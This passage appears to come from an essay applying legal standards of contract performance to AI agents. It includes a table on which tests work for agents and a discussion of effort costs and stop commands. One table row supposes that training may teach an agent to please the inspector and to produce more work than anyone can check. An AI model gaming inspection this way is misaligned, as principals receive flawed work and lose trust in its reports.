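| it meets every stated term | In part | Software can check the terms, and failing a check costs the agent no wages. But the agent may neglect whatever the terms leave out. |
| it substantially serves its purpose | In part | The agent can ask whether the defects defeat the purpose. It can't pay for them, and it has no lost pay to justify leniency. |
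| the principal accepts it | In part | The principal still has to live with the result. But an agent can produce more work than anyone can inspect, and training may teach it to please the inspector. |
| more effort is not worth its cost | Not at all, as courts apply it | Courts judge effort by comparing human performers or companies, whose costs and temptations are different. |
| the authority to act ends | Whole | A deadline or a stop command works whatever the performer wants, and software can enforce it. |

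The calculation for the next pass works well for an AI agent, but it comes from economics, so it doesn't show that the legal test of effort fits. A court would ask how much effort a reasonable person or a similar company would have made. A careful clerk might stop after two passes because a third would take a week, while the AI agent can make the third for $40 and find duplicates worth $540. On another task, the clerk might finish in five minutes by telephoning a colleague, while an agent without a telephone runs searches all night. Copying the clerk's level of effort would give the wrong answer in both cases, so the firm should use the agent's actual costs.

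Software alone can enforce all of the authority rule except the part about changed circumstances. An AI agent working through the customer records may never see the letter announcing the lawsuit.
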